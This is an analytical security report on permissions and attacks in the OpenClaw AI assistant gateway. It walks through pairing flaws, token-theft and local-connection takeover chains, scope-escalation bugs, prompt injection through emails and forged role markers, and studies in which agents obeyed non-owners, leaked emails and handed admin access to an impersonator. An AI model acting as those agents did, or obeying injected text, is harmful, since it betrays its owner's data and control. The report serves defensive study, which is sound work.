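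Services sign their requests so that the gateway can detect forgeries. The service and the gateway share a secret, which the service uses to calculate a short value, the signature, from the content of each request. The gateway repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the values differ. Someone who doesn't know the secret cannot calculate the right value for a new or altered request.

In the 10 webhook advisories, this check was missing or had exceptions. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the adapter for Telnyx, a telephone and text-message service, had no check, and the Telegram adapter skipped its check when it should not have. The adapter for Twilio, a similar service, could be set to exempt requests that appeared to come from the same machine. Many installations run a proxy, a program that relays outside traffic, on that machine. This can make requests from the internet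 look local, so the exemption could disable the check for all of them. The documentation described the option only as "less secure". The developers removed such exceptions and made the adapters verify every request.

The remaining 12 advisories mostly concern what happens after the gateway has identified the sender. One adapter wrote a Telegram bot's secret token to its logs, and anyone who found it there could operate the bot. Another passed data from Slack events to the model without cleaning it, though an event with a valid signature can still contain an injection.

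### Pairing a device

Device pairing lets a phone, computer or other machine connect to the gateway itself. Each device has a pair of cryptographic keys, and OpenClaw derives the device's ID from them. A challenge signed by the device is stronger evidence of identity than a chat account, because the gateway can check the signature itself instead of relying on Telegram to identify the sender.

The codes also differ in who redeems them. In chat pairing, the newcomer receives a code and the owner redeems it. To connect a phone, the owner creates a setup code and the phone redeems it. Anyone who has the setup code can therefore use it, and OpenClaw tells owners to treat it like a password. The setup code works once and expires after ten minutes.

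An official OpenClaw phone app that presents a valid setup code usually connects without a further prompt. Over a secure connection, it receives full operator access by default, which includes changing settings and approving commands. Mara can select limited access instead, which excludes administrative control but still includes approving commands. If she wants to let Jonas chat with the assistant but sends him a setup code by mistake, he could control her gateway from his phone, whereas chat pairing would have given him access only to direct messages.

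The assistant can send Mara a setup code on Telegram if she installs a plugin for this. For the next ten minutes, anyone else who can read that chat could use the code before she does. Revoking a setup link does not remove a device that has already used it. According to OpenClaw, she has to remove the device separately.

Before version 2026.2.2, the gateway could skip the device identity check if a connection included an access token, without first verifying that the token was valid. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) rates this flaw 9.8 out of 10 (Critical), since an attacker could potentially gain operator access without pairing a device.

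### ClawJacked and the trust in local connections

In February 2026, the company Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in device pairing that it named ClawJacked. The company's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) traces the flaw to the assumption that any connection from the gateway's own machine is trustworthy. The owner's command-line tools and desktop app connect that way, and the gateway approved new devices on local connections without showing a prompt.

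Web pages run code on the owner's machine. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, explains that the assistant's gateway recognised local connections by their network address. A connection opened by a hostile page in the owner's browser has the same local address as one opened by the owner's own tools. The gateway checked which website a connection came from only for some kinds of client, and it set no limit on password guesses from local connections. A hostile page could therefore guess the gateway's password, register itself as a trusted device and take control of the assistant.

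Pairing could have stopped the attack at its last step, after the page had guessed the password. A pairing request on Mara's screen would have shown her that an unknown device was trying to connect, but the device was approved automatically, so she saw no request.

Oasis Security described OpenClaw as "trivially vulnerable" to takeover by any website its user visited. The project's own advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the problem "serious, but conditional", because the user had to open a malicious page and the attacker had to guess the password. The password is a real obstacle only if it is strong. In tests, Luz made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try a list of 100,000 passwords in about five minutes. Guessing a pairing code at almost the same speed would take decades, because the codes are random, unlike most passwords people choose.

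OpenClaw released a fix in version 2026.2.25 within a day of receiving the report. Miggo's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* lists three changes. The gateway now also checks the website of origin for other browser clients, and it limits failed password attempts from browsers even when the connection is local. It no longer automatically approves pairing requests from browsers, except for its own Control UI. According to OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286*, the origin check still had a gap for connections through a trusted proxy, which OpenClaw closed in version 2026.3.11.

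OpenClaw still approves some local connections automatically. It says this makes the software smoother to use on one machine, while devices elsewhere on the network still need explicit approval by default. An owner can also let new nodes join without a prompt from chosen network addresses, but this setting doesn't apply to browsers or operator apps. Automatic local approval saves Mara from confirming each tool she installs on her own computer. However, malware on that computer could find the gateway's password or token and pair itself without her ever seeing a request.

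## Permission levels and who may change them

After the gateway identifies the account sending a message, it must determine what that account may do. OpenClaw has two sets of permissions. One covers chat accounts and separates the people who can talk to the assistant from the one person who can also control it. The other covers apps and devices that connect directly to the gateway. Mara has a role in both, as command owner on Telegram and as an operator in her browser.

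### The levels in order

The table starts with the least authority and ends with the node, which is separate from the rest. It assumes OpenClaw's default settings, under which commands run without an approval prompt.

| Level | Example | What they can cause | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | An unknown Telegram account | A pairing request | Nothing |
| Group member | Lena | If Mara lets her address the assistant, a run that can execute backup.py or send the invoices | Nothing |
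| Paired sender | Jonas | The same, from a direct message | Nothing |
| Command owner | Mara's Telegram account | The same, plus owner-only commands | Settings, and the outcome of approval requests |
| Operator | Mara's browser | Whatever its scopes allow | Everything, if it has the admin scope |
| Node | Mara's home computer | It runs the commands that the gateway sends it | Nothing on the gateway |

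The supplier has no permission level because he has no account with the assistant. His email takes effect through any run that opens it, using the tools available in that run.

Pairing lets Jonas talk to the agent, but OpenClaw reserves certain commands for the command owner, including "/config" for the gateway's settings, "/diagnostics", and "/export-trajectory". The command owner can also answer exec approvals. Ordinary code checks the account before it carries out these commands, so Jonas can't run them by persuading the model.

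Reserving "/config" for Mara protects her settings only if she also restricts Jonas's tools or confines them to a sandbox. The gateway keeps its settings in a file on Mara's computer, and if a run that Jonas starts can execute any shell command there, it could edit that file.

Software can also fail to keep permission levels separate. GitLab lists a flaw in the Slack adapter that affected owners who had opened direct messages to everyone. The adapter let anyone who could send the assistant a direct message use privileged commands, even if the owner only wanted to let strangers ask questions.

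### The first-owner rule

A new gateway has no command owner until the first approved pairing sets one. Later approvals do not replace that owner or add another. This rule suits the usual installation, in which Mara pairs her own phone first.

Suppose Jonas is visiting while she installs the assistant, and she approves his code before pairing her own account. She meant to let him ask questions, but his Telegram account can now use "/config" and approve dangerous actions. When she pairs her own account later, she becomes an ordinary paired sender. If she then turns on exec approvals without naming other approvers, Jonas can approve her backup from his phone, but she can't from hers.

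Mara still controls the computer, so once she notices the problem, she can put her own account number in the owner setting. OpenClaw's diagnostic command, "openclaw doctor", warns when there is no command owner, but here the owner is set to the wrong person. The owner setting is separate from the list of paired accounts, so she should check both if she wants to remove Jonas.

An older installation can go wrong in the same way. If Mara paired her account before OpenClaw introduced the rule, her owner setting may still be empty, in which case OpenClaw will record the next person she admits as the owner. The setting also covers only one channel. If it lists her Telegram account, her WhatsApp account has no owner privileges.

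The design is flawed because one approval can grant two permissions when Mara has only one in mind. It also makes a mistake about identity more harmful, because a stranger who poses as Jonas and gets the first approval gains control of the assistant's settings as well as a conversation with it. A separate question about whether this account should be the owner would prevent both errors but add one step.

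### Operator scopes

A scope is a named permission attached to a connection or credential. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists ten, of which these five matter most here.

| Scope | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Viewing status, logs and sessions | Reading what Jonas asked yesterday |
| Write | Sending messages and using tools | Starting the backup |
| Approvals | Answering approval requests | Consenting to backup.py |
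| Pairing | Managing devices | Admitting a new phone |
| Admin | Everything, including settings | Switching approval prompts on or off |

The other five are narrower permissions for sessions, questions and voice conversations. Write includes read, and admin includes every other scope.

The gateway determines which scope a request needs from the request's details. For example, sending the agent an ordinary message needs the write scope, but resetting the session needs admin. According to OpenClaw, the gateway rejects any method that has no assigned scope. If a developer forgets to assign one to a new method, the method is therefore unusable, which is safer than making it available to everyone.

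Scopes limit access only if people connect with credentials tied to specific scopes. On several of the gateway's web interfaces, anyone with its shared password gets the full default set of scopes, even if they request fewer. If Mara wants Jonas to have only read access, she can't give him that password.

An operator gives instructions to the gateway, while a node provides commands that the gateway can call, such as taking a photo or running a shell command. A node connection can't use the operators' methods. When a phone joins through a setup code, OpenClaw gives it a node token with no scopes.

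### Granting only what one holds

Mara may want a colleague to admit new devices without being able to change her settings. The pairing scope makes this possible, but only with a rule against escalation, which says that a party may grant only permissions it already holds. If G is the set of scopes that the grantor holds and R is the set that the new device requests, the gateway should accept the approval only if

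R ⊆ G.

Without this rule, the pairing scope would be worth as much as admin. A colleague who had only the pairing scope could connect a second device, request admin for it, and approve the request himself. With the rule, the second device gets at most what the first one has, and any device that it admits gets at most what it has:

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …

However long the chain becomes, nobody in it has more authority than the person who started it.

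The first administrator can't receive permission from an earlier one, so OpenClaw makes an exception for the owner's browser when someone sets it up on the gateway's own machine. The setup uses a short-lived credential that works only once.

Nodes need an additional rule because their tokens carry no scopes. A token with no scopes always passes the subset test, so that test alone would let anyone with the pairing scope admit a node. A false node could do harm because the assistant might send it commands containing private information and then rely on its answers. OpenClaw therefore requires admin to admit a device as a node. The commands that the node offers need separate approval, which also requires admin if they include shell commands.

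Mara can also cap a person's scopes with a named role. Let D be the scopes approved for the device, I those that the settings grant to the person's verified identity, C any limit on the current session, and M the role's maximum. The connection then receives

(D ∪ I) ∩ C ∩ M.

If Jonas's device grants read, his identity adds write, and his role allows only read, he ends up with read. The intersection accounts for scopes that include others, as write includes read, so a role limited to read reduces a write permission to read instead of removing it.

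### The approval path that skipped the check

In the spring of 2026, three advisories described ways around the subset rule in OpenClaw. The first to be fixed was in the gateway's own method for approving devices. Before version 2026.3.22, someone with the pairing scope could use that method to approve a device for broader scopes than their own, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026).

Operators can also approve a device with the command "/pair approve", which was still vulnerable. GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026), which reproduces the official advisory for CVE-2026-33579, explains that the command called the device approval function without passing on the caller's scopes. The function could not compare the request with those scopes and approved the device anyway. A caller with pairing rights but no admin rights could therefore create an administrator.

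OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.28 by passing the caller's scopes along. The failure also suggests that the function itself should refuse any approval that arrives without them. If a programmer then adds another path and forgets to pass the scopes, the new path will fail on its first use and somebody will repair it.

The third advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026), found that the node approval path did not consistently check the approver's scopes either. So the developers had to enforce one rule in at least three places, much as each channel adapter's developer had to choose the right label for a sender.

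The official advisory rates CVE-2026-33579 as Critical, although an attacker already needed pairing rights. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) listed no exploitation as of 1 April, but that was only a day after the advisory appeared. OpenClaw has since also documented that a paired device without the admin scope can manage only its own pairing entry, so it can't approve a second device.

### Permission to change the permissions

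The subset rule doesn't help when an attacker takes over a connection that already has every scope. CVE-2026-25253, which OpenClaw fixed on 30 January 2026, allowed this through a single link. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes how the attack worked:

1. The Control UI accepted a gateway address from a link and connected to it automatically.
2. It sent the owner's stored access token to that address, which could belong to an attacker.
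3. Code on the attacker's page used the token to connect to the real gateway through the owner's browser. The gateway did not check which website the connection came from.
4. The token had the admin and approvals scopes, so the attacker could switch off confirmation for commands and move them from the container to the machine itself.
5. The attacker could then run any command.

Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst, who found the flaw, said the attack took milliseconds after the owner visited the page. An approval prompt would not have helped Mara, because the attacker could switch it off before running anything. The attack also did not depend on deceiving the model. Levin told The Hacker News that the sandbox and similar safeguards were designed to contain a misled model, and that users might wrongly expect them to contain this attack too.

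Anyone who can switch off approvals can act without them. This was also true in ClawJacked, which likewise ended with the attacker controlling the gateway. If the stolen token had carried only the write scope, the attacker could have asked the assistant to run a command, but any approval prompt would still have applied. Mara would therefore be safer using a connection without admin for everyday work and keeping the admin connection for changing her settings. This is less convenient, and it helps only if she doesn't leave both tokens in the same browser.

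### Why listing forbidden settings fails

People can change permissions through the model. OpenClaw gives the model a tool for changing the gateway's settings, so that Mara can ask for a change in ordinary language. The tool is available only in the owner's runs. Advisory GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr concerned gaps in the list of settings that the tool must not change.

According to the official advisory text in OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), some of the unprotected settings governed the operator's own policies. If the supplier's email misled the model during one of Mara's runs, the model could therefore loosen rules she had set to contain it.

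OpenClaw rated the flaw High even though only the owner could use the tool, because its security rules do not treat the model as a trusted party. A model working for Mara therefore doesn't automatically have her authority over the settings.

A list of forbidden settings stays complete only if the developers update it every time the software gains a sensitive setting. Suppose they remember with probability p each time, independently of the other times. After n new sensitive settings, the probability that the list is still complete is pⁿ. For n = 50, that is about 8 percent if p = 0.95 and about 61 percent if p = 0.99.

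Such omissions are hard to notice, since everything continues to work. With an allowlist, the software refuses any setting that isn't listed, so forgetting to add a harmless one disables a feature, and users will probably complain. In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw switched to an allowlist that covers a few prompt and model settings and the rules for when the assistant responds to mentions in groups.

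An allowlist can still contain a bad entry. For example, if one of the permitted prompt settings holds standing instructions, a misled model could copy a supplier's instruction into it and keep following that instruction in later runs. The developers have to assess every permitted setting, but there are far fewer of those than there are settings in the whole program.

Snyk, a security company, lists a flaw in OpenClaw similar to the one in the settings tool. It involves environment variables, which are values that a program reads when it starts. OpenClaw blocked some variables that a project folder might supply, but its list was incomplete, so someone who controlled the folder could override settings that governed how the program ran. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.20-beta.1.

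### Delegated work and revoked access

Permissions also have to stay correct as a task moves between parts of the system. The security company Trail of Bits found several failures of this kind when it audited OpenClaw under a programme it runs with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's engineers found hundreds of bugs and filed 51 issues across 19 projects in the programme's first week.

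ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account of the audit, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities. None was rated Critical, two were High, 16 Medium and six Low. OpenClaw fixed those that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

The absence of critical findings is encouraging. In an earlier blog post, OpenClaw said it had published 14 critical advisories between 10 January and 30 April and closed another 95 critical reports as invalid. But auditors and outside reporters don't search the same code in the same way, so comparing the two counts is a weak measure of progress. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since it supports OpenClaw and Steinberger runs one of its teams.

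One recurring fault was that permissions were not applied at every step of a request. An assistant can pass part of a task to a sub-agent, which is another run of the model with its own session. Suppose Mara gives Jonas a role that confines his work to a sandbox, and he asks for help sorting photos. If the main run starts a sub-agent without passing on the restriction, the sub-agent could work directly on Mara's computer.

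OpenClaw's documentation now applies the subset rule to such cases. A sub-agent inherits the sandbox requirement and the identity of the person whose session started it, and keeps that requirement even if the person's role changes. Copying the sub-agent's session identifier doesn't give anyone the right to start it.

The auditors also found inconsistencies where the software used several names for the same thing. The gateway might identify Jonas by a Telegram number, a GitHub login and a gateway profile. If Mara restricts one of these and a later check looks up another, her restriction has no effect. The remedy is to translate every name into one permanent identity before any check. OpenClaw does this when a role forbids certain AI models, so a person can't reach a forbidden model by using its alias.

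The third fault was that a task could keep using access after Mara had withdrawn it. Suppose Jonas starts a long task at noon and she reduces his role at 12:05. If the software checks his permissions only at the start, the task can continue all afternoon with rights he no longer has. The software has to check his permissions again before each new action.

OpenClaw now closes a person's connections as soon as an administrator assigns them a different role. If an administrator changes the scopes granted to someone's identity, the gateway also cancels the authority of any work that person has delegated, and restoring the scopes doesn't bring that authority back. A task must satisfy both the limits on models in force when it began and the current ones, so a later promotion can't expand the rights of a task already under way.

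Revocation is harder when one run contains text from two people. OpenClaw documents an exception for some runs that use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If Jonas's message has already been added to a colleague's task, it may continue to influence that task under the colleague's authority after Jonas loses his own, because the software can't always separate his text from the rest of the task.

These protections apply to people with a profile on the gateway, or with a chat account that an administrator has linked to one. If Jonas has only a paired Telegram account, Mara can stop new messages from him by removing him from the allowlist, but his old messages remain in the shared session, where the model can still read them. If the assistant has already sent him the invoices, removing him won't get them back.

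### Checking who owns the account

Some permissions depend on the target of an action as well as the person who requests it. A customer may change the email address on her own account but not on someone else's. AI Village's *Meta AI Agent Account Takeover* uses Meta's AI support agent to explain how an attacker could exploit a tool that doesn't check whether the requester owns the account. Its code is a simplified illustration, so it isn't evidence of how Meta built its system.

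In the illustration, the attacker asks the agent to link a new email address to another person's account. The agent takes the account name and the address from the message and passes them to a tool, which makes the change without checking who owns the account. The attacker then requests a password reset, and the reset message goes to the new address.

This can work even when the model understands the request and chooses the right tool, because the tool has authority over every customer's account and uses it for whoever asks. That makes the agent a confused deputy. A better model might refuse some of these requests, but only a check outside the model can guarantee that the requester owns the account.

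Two of the three designs AI Village proposes prevent the takeover. In one, the agent can only start the normal recovery process, which the customer completes through an address already on file. In the other, the tool itself requires a code sent to that address before making the change. With either design, an attacker could still flood the customer with verification messages unless the service limits them.

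AI Village prefers the third design, in which a separate policy layer checks every tool call. This puts the rules in one place, but the layer can still check the wrong thing. For example, the problem of several names can recur within a single request if the layer confirms that the requester owns the account given as "username" but the tool acts on a different account given as "account_id".

The example code for the policy layer contains another mistake. When someone asks to change an account's email address, the code sends that person a confirmation code and returns before reaching the ownership check. An attacker could name the victim's account, receive the confirmation code in his own mailbox, and use it to take over the account, unless the confirmation step, which the example leaves out, checks ownership.

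## What the model can enforce by itself

Pairing and allowlists determine who may start a run, but not whose text may influence it. An owner can easily assume that one list controls both. Once outside text is in the model's input, it is largely up to the model to keep that text from redirecting the task.

### Starting a request and influencing it

When Mara asks for a summary of her inbox, she alone starts the run, but the supplier's email helps determine what happens next. OpenClaw's documentation distinguishes between who can start a run ("trigger authorization") and what content can influence it ("context visibility").

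| Event | Who starts the run | Whose text can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Mara asks for a summary of her inbox | Mara | Mara, the supplier, and anyone else whose email the assistant opens |
| Mara replies to Lena's group message and asks the assistant to handle it | Mara | Mara, Lena, and other members whose recent messages the gateway includes |
| Mara forwards Lena's message in her direct chat | Mara | Mara, Lena, and Jonas if he shares the session |
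| Jonas asks a question in his direct chat | Jonas | Jonas, and Mara if they share the session |
| An unpaired stranger writes | Nobody | Nobody |

Mara wants some of this influence. The supplier's words have to determine what the assistant tells her about his invoice, but they shouldn't determine whether it sends a file. Suppose Lena writes in the group that everyone should eat at the Greek restaurant on Friday at seven, and that someone should send Tom the guest list. If Mara quotes the message and asks the assistant to book a table, it should take the place and time from Lena's message. If Mara writes only "Please deal with this", she may have meant the guest list too, and a careful human assistant would ask her.

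An outsider can also do harm without giving any instruction. If Mara asks the assistant to pay an emailed invoice that contains a fraudster's account number, the model can carry out her request exactly and still send the money to the wrong person. A model that ignored every injected instruction would not catch this, because Mara wanted it to take an account number from the email.

The gateway can reduce untrusted text's influence by withholding some of it from the model, such as messages from group members who aren't on Mara's list. Developers mark the remaining text as untrusted, train the model to rank instructions by source, and tell the model who its owner is.

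### Marking outside text

According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, the software puts boundary markers around outside content, such as web pages and text extracted from documents, and labels its source as external. It usually also adds a longer security notice, so the supplier's email can reach the model with an explicit warning.

The markers help only if the model follows them and outsiders can't fake them. Some programs for self-hosting models convert certain character sequences into the control codes that separate speakers' turns. An email containing such a sequence could look to the model as if it had ended and a new system message had begun. OpenClaw therefore strips common role markers from outside content. OpenAI and Anthropic do their own filtering for the models they host.

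*When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a trained model gives text more influence once the surrounding software has tagged it as privileged, so correct labelling is a security requirement. It cites ChatInject, an attack that forges role templates to make a tool's output look more privileged than it is. Better training alone doesn't remove this weakness, because a model that follows labels more faithfully is also more likely to follow wrong ones.

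### Training an order of priority

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction with full control of the machine, whoever wrote it. The paper proposes training the model to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on invented examples of such conflicts, using three levels of privilege, from highest to lowest: the system message from the model's provider, the user's message, and the results that tools return. OpenAI has since added a level for application developers between the system and the user.

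Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later paper from OpenAI, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy the instructions of role i. Starting with the most privileged role, the model should narrow the set at each step:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if some response satisfies both;
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise.

Suppose Mara's standing instructions allow the assistant to send invoices only to her accountant, and a supplier emails it an instruction to send the folder elsewhere. The two instructions conflict, so the model should ignore the supplier's.

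Without that standing instruction, a model that followed the rule literally would obey the supplier as well as Mara. Mara asked for a summary, and the supplier asked for the folder by email. The assistant could do both, so the two instructions don't conflict. To prevent the model from obeying the supplier, somebody has to tell or train it not to do anything requested only in a tool's output.

The order of priority also doesn't separate Mara from Jonas if the assistant presents both to the model as users. Guo and colleagues instructed a second model, which checked responses, to favor the later of two instructions with equal authority. Under that rule, if Mara writes "Don't share the invoices" and Jonas later writes "Send me the invoices", Jonas's instruction wins. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends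 the approach to five levels. Extra levels could place an owner above a guest, but the software would still have to give each message the right level.

Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on conflicts built from an existing set of instruction-following tasks. Guo and colleagues object that the attacks in that training never changed and that the method tends to make models refuse too much. In Guo and colleagues' method, each task has a privileged instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether the response obeyed it. An attacking model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the model in training, and revises it based on the result. The training also includes harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

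They applied this to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. The first three rows show how often the model withstood an attack or followed the right instruction, so higher is better. In the last row, lower is better.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
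| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |

The perfect score comes from a fixed set of attacks. For the last row, OpenAI hired 127 people who could refine their attacks after seeing each response. It offered a bounty, usually 510 dollars, split among those who broke a given task type on a given system. The testers still succeeded on more than one task in nine. The training also slightly lowered the model's score on a measure of user preference, from 0.46 to 0.40.

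Other defences show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The attacker moves second* that attackers who adapt to published defences can usually get past them, including some that had reported no successful attacks. A good score on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that Mara's assistant will resist someone who studies it and keeps changing the email.

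### Telling the model who its owner is

Since the order of priority ranks roles, an assistant with several users also has to identify which of them is the owner. The simplest way is to put the owner's name in the standing instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw agents that depended heavily on such instructions. Each of the six agents they name had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account, and access to the chat service Discord. The study put no limits on the agents' tools. Four agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

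The agents did most of what non-owners asked. Both Claude agents ran shell commands and handled files for a researcher who had no connection to their owner. One of the Kimi agents gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, with senders and subjects, after he claimed to be in a hurry. When he asked for the contents, it sent him the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number contained in an email, but sent the whole email, number included, when asked for it.

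One researcher changed his Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had been talking, the agent noticed that his account ID hadn't changed and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. There it accepted him as the owner, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave him administrative access.

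Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the standing instructions. That would have helped here, but the model would still have to compare the IDs every time, even when someone is pressing it to skip the check. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions, as these agents could, can also be talked into replacing the owner's ID. OpenClaw's owner-only commands compare the IDs in ordinary code.

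The agents also resisted many attacks. One dismissed more than 14 variations of forged administrator tags and similar tricks, and another refused to alter stored emails directly. Both Claude agents rejected an email from a researcher who posed as their owner and claimed that someone had stolen the owner's accounts. But they confirmed the owner's identity by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen. When a non-owner sent the same two agents identical requests to move a file, one refused and the other complied.

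These cases suggest that the agents judged mainly whether a request looked harmful, and much less whether the person was entitled to make it. Moving a file looks harmless, but whether it is acceptable depends on whose file it is and who is asking. Shapira and colleagues say such agents lack a "stakeholder model", an account of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else, and tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or forceful.

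As the researchers say, the study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often. Its setup was also more permissive than Mara's would be under the pairing policy, which would have kept most of the non-owners from reaching the model. But the lack of other controls makes the study more useful for judging what a model can enforce by itself, because little else could have stopped a request.

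A model can learn to tell instructions from data, and Guo and colleagues' training made one much better at it. Shapira and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that prompt injection is a structural feature of these systems because instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text and are "fundamentally indistinguishable". But the model's ability to separate them is a learned tendency, and nothing guarantees that it will hold for the next email.

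### Refusing dangerous commands

Wang and colleagues measured how often OpenClaw and five products based on it carried out dangerous tasks. Their 205 test cases covered 13 categories, ranging from gathering information about a network to stealing passwords and deleting files. The overall attack success rate was 19.4 percent for OpenClaw and ranged from 16.0 percent for MaxClaw to 54.9 percent for QClaw among the products based on it.

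Both the model and the software around it affected the results. OpenClaw carried out 40 of the 205 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and 50 with Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4 mini refused all 14 attempts to obtain credentials, while Kimi K2.5 complied with four. With Kimi K2.5, attempts to move from one computer to another succeeded 67 percent of the time in KimiClaw and 8 percent in OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to KimiClaw's more permissive software and greater ability to carry out tasks in several steps.

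The attacks worked best when the commands had ordinary uses. Across the six systems, tasks that involved exploring a computer or network succeeded more than 65 percent of the time on average. Mara might need many of these commands, such as listing files or showing network connections, to fix her own computer. The assistant should run them when she asks, but probably not when Lena does.

A test that contains only the command can't distinguish those cases, so the percentages are a poor measure of how well the systems enforce permissions. Some of the counted failures would be helpful responses if an owner had given the command. A model could also pass every test in the credential category by refusing to look up a password for anyone, including the person it belongs to.

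### How often injections succeed

The best evidence here on injections hidden in outside content comes from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, an agent worked on a harmless task for a user while the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code file. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and concealed it in its final answer to the user.

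| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Participants knew more than the supplier would, because they could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But requiring concealment lowers the rates, and Mara's invoices would be gone whether or not the assistant admitted it. The more resistant models took the harmful action in roughly 1 to 3 percent of cases.

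These figures show that the choice of model matters a great deal. OpenClaw cites them when it calls a strong model a "meaningful mitigation" and advises against giving tools to small or old models. The models tested date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the figures do not measure current models.

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted injections better than any other model tested in the competition. But in *Agents of Chaos*, agents running on its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, ran commands for people who weren't their owners. Those people asked directly instead of hiding instructions in data, so resistance to injection was of little use.

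### Repeated attempts

A low success rate for one attempt can become a high one for many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a success rate of 1 percent, 100 attempts give

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
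|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had the same 0.5 percent chance of success, about 30 scenarios should have had at least one successful attack. Only 13 did, so the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios.

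An average rate can mislead Mara in either direction. Her assistant may be safe against hundreds of emails of one kind and fail on the second email of another. An attacker who finds a weak spot can also reuse it. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. These attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. The researchers also took the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44 and 81 percent succeeded, depending on the model.

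The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on controls outside the model. Pairing stops the stranger from making any. Jonas can try as often as he likes, but Mara may notice a hundred strange messages from a friend. The supplier gets a new attempt whenever the assistant opens one of his emails, and he needs no permission to send more. A criminal who doesn't care whose invoices he gets can send one email to 100,000 people with such assistants. If every assistant opened it and the success rate was 0.5 percent, he would succeed about 500 times, even though each owner faced only one attempt.

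### Could a resistant enough model replace the other controls?

Some of this evidence favours relying on the model. On the same attacks, Gemini 3 Pro failed 16 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45 percent. If models keep improving like this, Mara's own mistakes may eventually put her files at greater risk than injections do. A model can also use context that a fixed rule would miss. It might recognise that her accountant has changed firms and that the new address is genuine, while an allowlist would block the email.

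Extra safeguards can also make a strong model less useful without making it safer. Guo and colleagues tested several, including repeating the privileged instruction, asking a second model to rewrite the answer, and choosing the best of four answers. Some of these helped the original GPT-5-Mini. With the trained version, the safeguards added little resistance and caused a larger loss of ability, and a few made both worse.

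But those safeguards all relied on a model's judgement too. The experiment didn't test an assistant with no tool for sending files, or one where code checks the sender's account. One of the safeguards, a second model that checked each response, still helped against people who could adapt their attacks. It reduced the share of tasks broken from 11.7 to 7.1 percent.

It is also hard to show that a model is resistant enough. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To support a claim that injections succeed less than once in 100,000 attempts, testers would need about 300,000 attempts with no successes, which is more than the competition collected across all 13 models. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack the testers had tried, and Nasr and colleagues found that attackers look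 for other kinds.

The strongest objection to relying on the model for enforcement applies even if nobody can trick it. The model can't determine from the text alone that a message came from Mara's account, that Jonas may ask questions but not read invoices, or that Mara withdrew his access yesterday. If the channel adapter reports the wrong account, a model that follows its instructions perfectly will still serve the wrong person. Attackers can also bypass the model, as they could with the stolen access token that let them switch off approvals.

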